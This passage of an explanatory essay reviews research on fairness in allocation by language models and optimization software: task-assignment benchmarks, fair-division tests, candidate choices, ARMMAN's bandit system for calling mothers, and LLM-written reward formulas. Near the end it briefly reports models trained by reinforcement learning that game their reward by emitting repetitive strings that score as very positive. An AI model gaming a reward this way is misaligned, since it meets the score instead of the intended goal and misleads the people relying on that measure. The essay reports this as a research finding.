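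The workers are smaller language models whose abilities vary widely, and the tasks are mathematics problems and questions that take several steps of research. Shi and colleagues sorted the tasks into 63 scenarios of 50 tasks each, so that the same workers tend to do well throughout a scenario. A mayor who wants the most correct answers for the least computing should therefore keep giving tasks to the same few workers. The benchmark measures efficiency by the return, which is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost.

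It measures equality with the Gini coefficient, which economists often use for incomes. If xᵢ is the number of tasks that worker *i* receives and *n* is the number of workers, the coefficient is:

G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*² × average number of tasks)

Suppose two workers get 9 and 3 tasks. The difference of 6 counts twice, once in each direction, so G = 12 / (2 × 4 × 6) = 0.25. If everyone gets the same number, G is 0. If *k* of the *n* workers share all the tasks equally and the rest get none, G is 1 − *k*/*n*. Shi and colleagues report 1 − G, so that higher numbers mean more equality. A score of 0.42 means the tasks are divided about as unequally as if five of the 12 workers shared them all equally and the other seven got none.

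The combined score multiplies equality by the return. The table compares some of the models with three simple rules.

| Who assigns the tasks | Equality (1 − G) | Return | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: pick whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: pick from those with the highest returns | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, the model with the best combined score | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
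| Kimi K2, the most equal model | 0.64 | 47.6 | 28.5 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.62 | 34.9 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 High, the least equal model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Choosing workers at random would score about 0.82 instead of 1, because over about 100 assignments luck gives some workers more tasks than others. A scenario takes roughly that many assignments once failed tasks go to a second worker. All 20 models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, so every one of them concentrated the work more than random choice would.

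An optimizer that maximized only the return would concentrate the work even more, because the workers never tire and a good worker's hundredth task yields as much as the first. The models stopped well short of that, as one might expect when the instructions also mention fairness, but they gave up a lot of equality for a modestly higher return. Always picking the worker with the fewest tasks so far beat all 20 models on the combined score, and picking at random beat 15 of them. Grok 4 did worse than the fewest-tasks rule on both equality and return.

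This is partly because some models assigned tasks based more on workers' reputations than on their results. At the start, the mayor sees a table of each worker's scores on standard tests. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each worker had a correlation of 0.88 with those scores but only 0.26 with the returns the workers produced. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76. Test scores are a poor guide to returns because they don't include cost, and a high-scoring worker may use a lot of computing for each answer.

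Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean utilitarian, putting the group's output ahead of equality. The models clearly concentrated the work, but the evidence that they did so for utilitarian reasons is weaker. A utilitarian mayor would follow the returns more closely than Grok 4 did. The prompt also describes a large and complex project, and most people in charge of one would give more work to whoever is good at it. The workers are programs that gain nothing from a commission, so a model might reasonably treat the tasks as jobs to finish rather than welfare to share. Forgetting earlier assignments is a less likely explanation, because although the mayor sees only the three most recent turns, the feedback after every assignment includes each worker's total so far and the current Gini coefficient.

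### Shorter answers and threats of dismissal

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues limited how much nine of the models could write before choosing a worker. When the models had to give their reasons in one short sentence, eight of the nine shared the work less equally. The researchers attribute this to models favouring efficiency when they think less, but the return rose for only five of the nine. The equality score of OpenAI's o3 fell even though its answers were no shorter, so length cannot explain that drop. The abstract of the revised paper, published in July 2026, no longer mentions output limits.

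Ten models also received prompts with a sentence or more of persuasion added. A threat of dismissal for unfairness and a promise that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position each raised the equality score by an average of 0.08 and lowered the return. Claude Sonnet 4's equality score changed most, rising from 0.48 to 0.70 when the model was threatened. Appeals to justice or to the team's shared values raised equality by only 0.02 to 0.03.

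The researchers infer that models respond more to rewards and penalties than to moral arguments. But the threat and the promise both began with "You must be fair to ensure the welfare of each member", while the moral appeals praised fairness without ordering it. That order may explain most of the difference. None of the four kinds of persuasion made any model's allocations as equal as random choice.

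### Equitable, envy-free or best for the worst-off

Belongings are harder to share out than tasks, because people value them differently. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, illustrate the main criteria with two people and three goods, which could be these:

| | Bicycle | Guitar | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 45 | 20 | 35 |
| Value to B | 35 | 40 | 25 |

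A division is equitable if it minimizes the gap between people's values for their own shares. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Under the maximin criterion, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the best division is the one in which the worst-off person does as well as possible. Under the utilitarian criterion, it is the one with the highest total value.

| A gets | B gets | Value to A | Value to B | Criterion |
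|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Bicycle | 35 | 35 | Equitable |
| Bicycle | Guitar | 45 | 40 | Envy-free |
| Bicycle | Guitar and lamp | 45 | 65 | Maximin |
| Bicycle and lamp | Guitar | 80 | 40 | Highest total |

The first two divisions leave one good unused. In the third, A envies B, because the guitar and lamp together are worth 55 to A. The perfectly equal division achieves equality by leaving both people worse off than they would be under the envy-free one.

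Hosseini and Khanna gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems about dividing goods, and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. The economists Herreiner and Puppe had put the same problems to people in 2007. People often chose perfect equality, but the models hardly ever did. In one problem, 32.6% of people proposed the only division that gave everyone exactly the same value. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 tries, and the other models never did. The models more often produced divisions with a high total value, or envy-free ones, in which nobody prefers another person's share to their own.

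Another problem added five units of money. The goods could be divided among three people so that the first valued their share at 45, the second at 40 and the third at 45. Giving all the money to the second person brings everyone to 45, and 55% of human respondents did this. GPT-4o did so 8% of the time, Gemini 2%, and the other two models never did. This equal division is not free of envy, because the third person values the first person's good at 50. Giving the money to the third person instead removes the envy but leaves values of 45, 40 and 50. About 13% of human respondents chose this division, as did Gemini 4% of the time. The other three models never chose it.

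The models' explanations suggest that they missed the equal divisions because they tended to hand out goods one at a time, giving each to someone who valued it highly. This takes little calculation and produces a high total, but whether a division is equal depends on the whole combination of goods. With six goods and three people, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible divisions, because each good can go to any of the three or to nobody.

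Hosseini and Khanna then offered the models a menu of four or five divisions. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in four of them. These two models could recognize equal divisions, although they almost never produced them without a menu. Gemini and Llama still chose the equal division less than 2% of the time, and Gemini usually chose the one with the highest total.

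Telling the models to care about equality was much less effective than showing them an equal division. With that instruction, GPT-4o found the most equal division about 17% of the time, and the other models almost never did. An agent with the right goal can therefore still treat people very unequally because it can't find a plan that achieves that goal.

### Fairness in thousands of random problems

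In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of problems. In a typical problem, five people shared 15 goods. When told only to allocate the goods "fairly", the models reached 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value.

Perfect envy-freeness is often impossible when every good has to go to someone, so Cookson and colleagues focused on a weaker version. It allows one person to envy another if removing a single good from the other's share would end the envy. In the bicycle example, B gets a guitar worth 40 to B and envies A's bicycle and lamp, which are worth 60 to B. Without the bicycle, A's share would be worth only 25 to B, less than the guitar, so the division meets the weaker standard.

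A division that fails the test is scored by the person whose share falls furthest short. A score of 0.35 means that this person's share is worth 35% as much to them as someone else's share with one good removed. The average score was 0.35 for GPT-4o, 0.36 for Claude and 0.17 for Gemini. An established algorithm that maximizes the product of everyone's values, instead of the sum, passes every time and reached 86% of the highest total. Multiplying protects people with little, because raising someone from 10 to 20 doubles the product, while raising someone from 90 to 100 increases it by 11%. The models' totals were six to eight percentage points higher than the algorithm's, but their divisions left somebody with very little.

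Part of this result comes from how the researchers generated the values. In the standard problems, one person's values for all the goods could add up to more than twice another's. Giving each good to whoever values it most then favours the person with the larger numbers, who may want the goods more or may just rate everything higher. As the researchers widened these differences, the models' fairness fell quickly while the total value people received stayed high. The models were fairer in 4,835 real divisions from Spliddit, a website where each person spreads 1,000 points across the goods. But they were also fairer in the Spliddit divisions than in random problems where everyone's values had the same total, so differences in scale can't be the whole explanation.

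Cookson and colleagues also forbade the models to write out their reasoning, which probably made them more likely to use the one-at-a-time shortcut. Claude and Gemini got even closer to the highest total when the prompt listed everyone's values for each good together, which makes it easy to see who values it most. The results differed little between heirlooms for siblings and machines for company teams.

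Defining the weaker kind of envy-freeness in the prompt made the divisions fairer, but they were still less fair when fairness meant a larger loss in the total. Cookson and colleagues then described the same condition as a pure mathematics problem, without mentioning fairness or sharing goods. GPT-4o and Gemini then met the condition even when people's values differed a lot, but Claude did not. An operator who wants a particular kind of fairness may therefore get better results by giving the model the formula than by using the word "fairness".

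### When the models did divide equally

In Cookson and colleagues' problems with as many goods as people, the models were more likely to give everyone the same number of goods, even where this lowered the total. This fits the suspicion that models tend to choose uniform rules. However, when there were at least twice as many goods as people, the models mostly stopped giving everyone the same number.

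When everyone placed the same values on the goods, all the models Hosseini and Khanna tested except GPT-4o split the money equally, even though the goods were unequal in value. Suppose A and B both value a bicycle at 60 and a lamp at 40, and have 20 in money to share. If A gets the bicycle and B gets the lamp, splitting the money equally leaves A with 70 and B with 50, whereas giving all 20 to B would leave both with 60. The models gave everyone the same share of the money, which was easy to divide, and so preserved the inequality in the goods.

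In both cases, an equal split also takes the least calculation. The models may be using whichever shortcut is available, rather than showing a general preference for equality or concentration. Neither study tested this directly.

### Choosing between two candidates

AI systems often pick one person over another, many times, rather than divide something between them. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 models make such choices in 24 situations, including promotions, mortgages, layoffs and evictions. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the study, which bears on a political dispute over whether to treat individuals alike or correct for differences between groups.

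The models read documents about a man and a woman and chose one of the two people. Rozado presented each pair twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so a model that considered only the documents' content would choose women half the time. When being chosen was good for the person, the models chose the woman in 56.4% of about 24,000 decisions. Removing the line that stated each candidate's gender lowered this to 54.1%, probably because the names still indicated gender. When being chosen was bad for the person, they chose the man 51.3% of the time. Differences by ethnicity were tiny or absent. Because the genders were swapped, the choice of documents is unlikely to explain the main result.

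The position of a candidate's documents mattered about as much as gender. In the favourable situations, the models picked whoever came first 57.2% of the time. If a company always listed candidates alphabetically, this bias would favour the same people in every round. Shuffling the order would spread the advantage among the candidates.

These models had no target for the whole group, but a slight leaning towards women in each decision would add up to about 564 women in every 1,000 promotions if the average rate applied. Rozado also cites an earlier study in which models favoured women when they compared two CVs, but came closer to parity when they assessed each CV separately. Comparing people can thus introduce a difference that doesn't appear when each person is scored separately.

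A model can also rank a whole population by comparing its members two at a time. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested models that compared homeless households this way to decide who should get scarce help. The models had only a limited ability to predict caseworkers' actual decisions.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Instruction | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Be fair and efficient | Assign tasks one at a time to 12 workers | More concentrated than random choice |
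| Hosseini and Khanna | Find the fairest division | Divide three to six goods, sometimes with money | Seldom equal, but two of four models chose equality from a menu |
| Cookson and colleagues | Be fair | Divide goods without written reasoning | High totals and a lot of envy |
| Rozado | Choose one person | Compare two candidates | Near parity, with small leanings by gender and order |

The menu experiment is especially informative about causes because it used the same problems and models and changed only whether the models had to find a division themselves. It shows that the difficulty of finding a division explains much of the inequality for GPT-4o and Claude, but not for Gemini or Llama. Cookson and colleagues' similarly clean test, which reworded the problem, shows that the word "fair" brings in ideas that compete with the stated criterion.

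The first three studies also reward giving more to fewer people, because each additional task or good adds its full value however many a person already has. Real people usually benefit less from each additional thing they receive, so a model that maximized their total benefit would spread things out more. These experiments therefore can't show how models would distribute, say, food parcels or hours of care.

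The allocators in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may search better. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, tested the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra, but as a recipient rather than an allocator. They told each model that it was one of four pirates sharing a treasure and asked whether its share was acceptable or it wanted to swap with another pirate. The models were stricter than the 150 people who had answered the same questions, and had a stronger preference for envy-free divisions. Some people agreed to swaps that left them worse off and another pirate better off, but the models almost never did. A model that accepts only envy-free divisions as a recipient may still not produce them as an allocator, so results from one role don't reliably predict results in the other.

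### Models with targets for a population

No published study seems to have given a language model a target for a whole population and then measured how similarly it treated individual people, though several come close.

In *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity*, Jadhav and More (2026) told a model to reduce inequality in energy burden, the share of income that simulated households in Budapest spend on energy, without raising overall costs. Every six hours, the model set a price range, a carbon allowance per household and the weight of a subsidy for low-income homes. The Gini coefficient of energy burden fell from 0.351 to 0.305, and the average burden fell by 28%. The coefficient measures how the households fared rather than how uniformly the model treated them. The model saw only summary figures for the community and could not set a different price for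 each home, so the designers had already decided how uniform its policy could be.

In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model tried to maximize the welfare of 100 simulated workers by setting income taxes. It could choose the rates for seven income brackets, but everyone faced the same schedule and received an equal rebate. *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong et al., 2026) aimed to lower average loneliness in a simulated care home through social events for all residents and home visits for the loneliest. The language model only assessed the risks and fixed formulas made the decisions, so the study doesn't test how a model chooses between uniform and targeted treatment, though its setup would suit such a test.

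Models with more freedom have treated places differently. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026), agents trying to contain a simulated pandemic imposed stricter early limits on high-risk US states. *EpiWorld* (2026) compared a model to a fixed rule that responded in proportion to the severity of an outbreak. The model achieved a 36.5% reduction and the rule 21.4%. Their measures were about equally strict on average, and the model's advantage came from when and where it used them.

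Language models that give some groups more than others can still choose the wrong groups. In *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, Afane, Wang and Chen (2025) asked AI research tools to distribute 1,000 lead-testing kits for children among the neighbourhoods of each of three US cities. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 655 of Washington's kits to three postcode areas, which did not include the one with nearly twice the lead problem of any other. On average, the tools' top three choices included fewer than half of the neighbourhoods that most needed the kits.

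*From Prediction to Action* (2026) calls for benchmarks that track how an intervention's benefits and burdens fall on different people. A simple one could give an agent the earlier problem of dividing a cut of 12 units between two people, in which a uniform rule gives 6 and 6 and the cheapest plan gives 9 and 3. The Gini coefficient of the cuts would be 0 under the uniform rule and 0.25 under the cheapest plan, but it would also be 0.25 if the agent gave the larger cut to the wrong person. The test would therefore have to compare each person's cut with their cut in the best plan. It should also include a version in which the agent isn't told whose costs are higher, where equal cuts are the right answer.

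## Health workers' calls to mothers in India

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, has given software a goal for a whole population and lets it choose whom to help. Its mMitra programme phones pregnant women and new mothers from poor communities with a recorded health message every week until the child is one. Many women gradually stop listening. A personal call from a health worker can encourage them to start again, but ARMMAN has far too few workers to phone everyone. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) describes a study of 15,000 women in which health workers made 175 calls a week. At that rate, phoning each woman once would take 86 weeks.

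The goal is to keep total listening as high as possible, so ARMMAN uses software to try to find the women whose listening would increase the most if staff phoned them. Staff could instead phone women in the order they enrolled, or start with those most likely to stop listening.

### Ranking women by what a call would change

The software uses a model called a restless bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with a limited number of coins has to choose which machines to play, and the machines are "restless" if they change even while nobody plays them. In this model, each machine represents a woman and each coin represents a call.

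*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) classifies each woman every week as "engaging" if she listened to a message for more than 30 seconds at least once that week, and "not engaging" otherwise. Each woman has some chance of moving from one state to the other by the following week, and a call from a health worker can change that chance. The software's score for a week is the number of women who listen, and health workers can make only a fixed number of calls.

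The software cannot compare every possible plan, because 7,668 women with two states each have 2⁷⁶⁶⁸ possible combinations of states. The mathematician Peter Whittle proposed a shortcut in 1988. In his method, the planner receives an imaginary payment for each week in which nobody phones a particular woman. Her Whittle index is the smallest payment that would make not phoning her as good as phoning her. The software calculates each woman's index, and health workers phone the women with the highest indices.

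The index has a simple formula if a call has no effect on women who already listen and all future weeks count equally. Take a woman who isn't listening. Let *p* be her chance of listening next week without a call, *q* her chance with a call, and *r* her chance of continuing from one week to the next once she listens. Her index is:

(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *r* + *p*)

The numerator is the effect of a call on next week's listening. Dividing it by the denominator gives the total weeks of listening gained. The effect fades quickly if the mother would soon stop listening again (a low *r*) or would soon have started again without help (a high *p*).

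Suppose that neither Meena nor Rekha is listening, and a health worker has time to phone one of them.

| | Meena | Rekha |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening next week without a call (*p*) | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of listening next week with a call (*q*) | 15% | 60% |
| Chance of continuing once she listens (*r*) | 80% | 80% |
| Share of weeks she listens in the long run without calls | 20% | 60% |
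| Whittle index (weeks gained from a call) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Meena is much less likely to listen, but the software phones Rekha because a call to her gains more.

The index isn't always higher for women who listen more. If a call raised Meena's chance to 25%, her index would be 0.8 and she would get the call, even though the immediate effect would still be larger for Rekha (30 percentage points against 20). Rekha would probably have started again soon anyway. In simulations by Mate and colleagues, a rule based only on the next week's effect could do worse than choosing women at random, because it didn't account for how soon women would start again without a call.

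The real probabilities are unknown, and few women have had enough calls to estimate theirs individually. Mate and colleagues therefore sorted 4,238 earlier participants into 40 clusters by how their listening changed without calls, and pooled the data within each cluster to estimate the effect of a call. A second model predicted a new woman's cluster from details such as her age, education and income. All women in the same cluster and state get the same index, which can be wrong for an individual woman.

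### The trials

In 2021, Mate and colleagues tested the system on 23,003 women, randomly divided into three groups. One group received the usual service, in which women could ask for a call but ARMMAN didn't initiate any. In each of the other two, health workers made an average of 225 calls a week for seven weeks. They phoned women in order of enrolment in one group and followed the software's ranking in the other.

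The researchers measured the drop in listening by counting how many fewer women were listening each week than at the start, then adding up the seven weeks. The total was 1,944 with the usual service. Calling women in order of enrolment reduced it by 101, or 5.2%, and calling the women the software chose reduced it by 622, or 32.0%. That is about 0.4 extra weeks of listening for each call the software chose and 0.06 for each call made in order.

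In the first week, all the software's calls went to women who weren't listening, compared with 64% of the calls made in order. By the seventh week, 31.2% of those women in the software's group were listening, compared with 13.7% in the group called in order.

The software's calls beat no calls by a statistically significant margin, though only just (p = 0.044). The software's group also had 28.3% less drop-off than the group called in order, but a difference that large is more likely to arise by chance (p = 0.098). The trial is therefore weaker evidence that the software beats calling in order than that it beats not calling.

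By 2024, the system had served 350,000 mothers. More listening matters only if it improves health. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it did in a trial with 34,453 women, using a later version of the software. Listening rose by 3.6% among the women the software chose for phone calls and fell by 8.5% among women in the control group whom it would have chosen.

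Health workers then asked women in both groups more than 20 questions about their health knowledge and behaviour. In the first two of three cohorts, 30.6% of the women who had received a call were taking calcium after giving birth, compared with 24.4% of the control group. For iron, the figures were 28.3% and 23.4%, a difference that could more easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.098).

Dasgupta and colleagues also report better knowledge of the baby's birth weight. But about 99% of women in both groups said they knew it, and an answer counted as correct if the baby weighed at least 2.5, presumably kilograms. The higher score may therefore reflect heavier babies or chance rather than better knowledge.

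Most of the other questions showed no clear difference, and with this many questions, we would expect about one to pass the usual significance test by chance. Also, one group in the comparison included only women who had answered the health worker's call, while the other included everyone the software would have chosen. Women who answer such calls may take better care of their health anyway. The trial provides some evidence that the calls change behaviour, but much less than it provides for the effect on listening.

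### Women whom nobody phones

Software that maximizes a total does not need to spread its calls. In the first week of the 2021 trial, the software chose women from only four clusters, while calls made in order of enrolment reached women from 20. About 80% of the women in both groups got no call from ARMMAN in seven weeks, because it could make so few. Given enough time, calling in order of enrolment reaches everyone, but a woman with a low index may never be called if enough others rank above her.

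ARMMAN's own rules also affect who gets a call. In the later trial, health workers could phone each woman only once, so the software had to move down its list. Women were eligible only if they had answered at least one automated message in the previous four weeks, so that staff didn't waste calls on dead numbers. This rule cut the number of women in the trial from 34,453 to 19,970. It also excluded women who had stopped answering altogether and might have needed the most help.

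Missing a call has limited consequences, because every woman still receives the recorded messages and can request a call by ringing ARMMAN and hanging up. However, inequalities by caste or religion would be hard to detect. According to *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022), ARMMAN does not collect data on either, so the researchers tested for fairness by income and education.

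Zhao, Boehmer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Foundation-model-based Multiagent System to Accelerate AI for Social Impact*, suggest several ways to make the system fairer. It could guarantee each woman enough help within a certain time. Instead of maximizing total welfare, it could maximize the welfare of the worst-off (maximin) or the product of everyone's welfare (Nash welfare).

The two-woman example can show what might be lost under such rules. Suppose 500 women like Meena and 500 like Rekha aren't listening, and health workers can make 100 calls.

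| Rule | Calls to women like Meena | Calls to women like Rekha | Weeks of listening gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 20 calls by lottery, the rest by index | 10 | 90 | 58 |
| At least 30 calls for each type | 30 | 70 | 54 |
| All calls by lottery | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Maximin | 100 | 0 | 40 |

Assigning 20 of the calls by lottery reduces the gain by only 3% and gives every woman at least a 2% chance of a call each week. Over a year, a woman who never starts listening again has a 65% chance of getting at least one call. The lottery also provides new data on how women like Meena respond to calls. If the software never chose them, ARMMAN could not discover that it had underestimated the effect of calling them.

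Maximin gives every call to women like Meena, because they listen least. Nash welfare would also start with them, because a call increases their listening by a larger percentage than other women's.

In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) simulated a larger population based on ARMMAN's programme, with 800 mothers, half of them with high incomes and half with low. When the software maximized the total, 78% of its calls went to the high-income mothers. Xiong and Tambe then tried six preferences, such as favouring low-income or older mothers, and each one lowered the total. In one run, raising older mothers' share of the calls from 47.6% to 54.0% lowered the total by only 0.9%. The loss for real women could be quite different from the loss in a simulation.

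### From an official's priority to a reward for each woman

A programme manager is more likely to say "focus on older mothers" than to write a formula. In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Google's Gemini Pro, to translate such priorities into rewards. Their system works in five steps:

1. The manager types a priority. The language model also receives a list of what ARMMAN knows about each woman, such as her age, income and who owns her phone.
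2. The language model writes several possible reward formulas as computer code. One formula for older mothers gave 1 point for each week a woman listened, or 1.2 points if she was in the oldest age group.
3. For each formula, a learning algorithm finds a calling policy that earns as many points as possible in a simulation.
4. The software reports how the resulting listening was divided among groups, by age, education, income and so on.
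5. The language model picks the formula whose results best match the priority, and uses it as an example when writing the next set.

The language model turns a goal for the population into a number of points for each woman, and the bandit software uses those points to decide whom to phone.

Behari and colleagues tested 16 priorities in a simulation based on data from 7,668 women. For each priority, a person wrote a formula that defined success. A score of 0 meant doing no better than random calls, and 1 meant doing as well as software trained on the human formula. Rewarding everyone's listening equally, as ARMMAN's software did, scored 0.57 on average. The language model's first formulas scored 0.87, and those it wrote after the feedback in steps 4 and 5 scored 0.93.

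The system had trouble with vague priorities. For women who were "technically challenged", the human formula favoured those who used their husband's or family's phone. The language model first favoured women who were illiterate, used their husband's phone or preferred evening calls. After feedback, one of its formulas favoured only women who both used their husband's phone and were linked to certain health organizations. The feedback could not correct the misunderstanding because the same model that had misread the phrase also judged the results. Behari and colleagues recommend that health experts check how the calls would affect each group.

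Even a correctly understood priority can be hard to express as points. If women like Meena earn *w* points for each week they listen and women like Rekha earn 1, Meena's index becomes 0.4*w*, while Rekha's stays at 0.6. Women like Rekha still get all the calls when *w* is 1.4, but women like Meena get them all when *w* is 1.6. No value of *w* reliably produces a 30/70 split, because the software ranks women one at a time and the points don't depend on how the calls are split. The change is more gradual in a real population, where women's indices vary, but a small change in points can still move many calls.

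In Xiong and Tambe's simulation, a mild preference had a large effect. Their system keeps the original reward for listening and has a language model add a small bonus for phoning women in the favoured group. Their example of a preference is to "slightly prefer" certain mothers. The prompt set a target of 50% of the calls, but when the preference was for low-income mothers, their share rose from 22% to 75%, turning a strong skew towards richer mothers into an almost equally strong skew towards poorer ones.

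The feedback contributed to the problem in at least one run. After older mothers' share reached 53.3%, the automatic report listed the 50% target as met but also recommended a larger bonus to reach 50%. Xiong and Tambe prove that their method arrives at a plan in which neither the total nor the preference can improve without worsening the other, but the proof assumes that the feedback points in roughly the right direction.

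### When priorities conflict

A manager may also have two goals that compete for the same calls, such as helping low-income women and helping older women. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) found that Behari and colleagues' system handled such requests unpredictably. It sometimes chose a formula that strongly favoured one group, or one that was worse for both groups than another formula it had already written.

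Their remedy was to let the language model write the formulas but have ordinary software choose among them. The software scores each formula on how well it serves each priority, then combines the scores by a rule that the manager selects in advance. Suppose the language model has written four formulas that would increase listening by these amounts:

| Formula | Low-income women | Older women | Chosen by |
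|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | Utilitarian rule (highest sum) |
| 2 | 20% | 8% | Nash rule (highest product) |
| 3 | 12% | 12% | Egalitarian rule (highest minimum) |
| 4 | 10% | 7% | None |

All three rules reject formula 4, which is worse for both groups than formula 2 or 3. Choosing among the other three is a value judgement, and this design makes the manager responsible for it instead of leaving it to the language model.

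Verma and colleagues tested 12 pairs of priorities in simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls a week. With each of the three rules, their system served the two priorities better than the earlier system did, measured by either the sum of the two improvements or the smaller one.

The researchers also looked for side effects on groups that the manager hadn't mentioned. In one case, a request to prioritize low-income women reduced listening among highly educated women. The table shows the average results when the researchers asked for one or two priorities, with and without a request to leave other groups' shares alone. A larger side effect means a bigger change in how listening was divided among the other groups.

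| Who chooses the formula | Asked to avoid side effects? | Gain for favoured groups | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | No | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| Language model | Yes | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Software with a fixed rule | No | 13.1% | 0.316 |
| Software with a fixed rule | Yes | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Asking the language model to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the gain for the favoured groups. When software measured the side effects and included them in the score, the side effects fell by about two thirds and the favoured groups kept their full gain. The requirement to avoid side effects concerned how listening was divided across the whole population, which is easy to calculate from simulated results but hard to judge by reading a formula.

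Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, trained a much smaller language model to write the formulas, so that a charity could run it cheaply without sending private data to an outside company. Measured by human-written formulas, its policies scored 91% to 97% as high as those from Behari and colleagues' method with the larger Gemini 2.0.

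When asked to favour "both young and elderly" women, a version of the model with standard training wrote a formula that also gave points for low income and little education. Kim and colleagues suggest that such formulas come from treating low education or income as a sign of youth. Their training method, which makes the model more cautious about ambiguous examples, removed the points for low income but kept those for little education. A 30-year-old woman who had left school early would therefore still have gained points under a priority meant for younger and older women.

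*Health Facility Location in Ethiopia* (2026) warns that rewards written from language often risk distorting the original goal, and that turning nuanced advice into exact numbers can take a lot of expertise. All four tests of reward-writing for ARMMAN's programme used simulations. Verma and colleagues had to invent the effects of calls because the real data contained too few calls. The computer scientist Milind Tambe co-authored all four studies and both trials, so tests by independent researchers would be valuable.

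### Helping those at most risk or those who gain most

ARMMAN's researchers originally tried to predict which women would stop listening. Many public programmes similarly estimate how badly each person will do without help and start with those at greatest risk, partly because they can estimate risk from ordinary records. To estimate how much someone would gain from help, they need data on similar people with and without it, preferably from a randomized trial.

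In the earlier example, targeting by risk would send the health worker to Meena and gain 0.4 weeks of listening, while targeting by benefit would send her to Rekha and gain 0.6. In other cases, people at high risk may also gain the most. Sharma and Wilder (2025) investigated this in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, using data from five randomized trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery.

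In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but their gains varied widely for reasons that risk didn't explain. When the researchers could estimate each person's gain accurately, targeting by benefit was substantially better than targeting by risk. This usually held even when the estimates were somewhat biased or the policymaker cared more about helping people who were worse off.

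Accurate estimates of benefit are hard to get. To produce them, Sharma and Wilder let their model see part of the outcomes in advance, which no real programme can do. In most of the trials, the information collected about people was not enough to predict who would gain most. If the person at higher risk also gains more in 70% of pairs of people, and the difference in gains is similar in every pair, a model that estimates benefits has to put more than 70% of pairs in the right order to do better than choosing by risk. A charity with little data on the effects of its help may therefore do better to target by risk, even if it only wants the highest total gain.

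The choice of which benefit the software estimates also matters. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, points out that the value of a reminder depends on how much it increases the use of a service and how much good the service does. The people who respond most to reminders may not be those who benefit most from the service. In a case study of reminders to renew food benefits in the United States, response to reminders and benefit from the service matched less well for nonwhite recipients, so targeting reminders only for the best overall result could produce large racial gaps in who kept their benefits.

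ARMMAN's index measures only the first of these, the extra weeks of listening from a call. If each message did Meena more than 1.5 times as much good as Rekha, phoning Meena would improve health more, even though it gained fewer weeks of listening. The later trial hints that this could happen. In its third cohort, where women already listened more, the calls made no detectable difference to health knowledge or behaviour. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest that regular listeners had already heard the important advice, because the messages repeat it. If so, a week of listening is worth more to a woman who has missed most of the messages, and a reward that counts every week equally undervalues calls to her.

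## A text generator trained so that half its biographies are about women

ARMMAN's software could not reliably split calls 30/70 between two kinds of women, because the points for each woman didn't depend on the overall split. Developers of language models have the same problem when they want a feature to appear in a fixed share of outputs. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman started with a model that wrote short biographies, only 7.4% of them about women, and tried to raise that share to half.

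Reinforcement learning is the usual tool for changing a model's behaviour. The model writes many texts, a program scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of text more likely. The score is normally a pointwise reward, which means it depends only on the text being scored.

Suppose a biography earns *W* if it is about a woman and *M* if it is about a man. If a share *q* of the biographies are about women, the average reward is:

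*qW* + (1 − *q*)*M*

This is a straight line in *q*, so it has no peak in the middle. The best model writes only about women if *W* is larger than *M*, and only about men if *M* is larger. If they are equal, every share is equally good. A goal of one half needs a curve that peaks there, such as −(*q* − 0.5)², but nobody can work out *q* from a single biography.

### How rewards narrow a model's outputs

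The same reasoning explains why reinforcement learning tends to make a model's outputs more alike. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, points out that a model gets the highest average reward by producing only the best text, or only texts that tie for best. A perfect measure of human preferences would not solve this, since people who agree on which story is best still don't want to read only that one.

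Khalifa and colleagues compared several ways of training a model to write very positive text. One of the resulting models produced "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" in all 10,000 samples. Another produced strings such as "High quality performance high quality performance product", which also scored as very positive.

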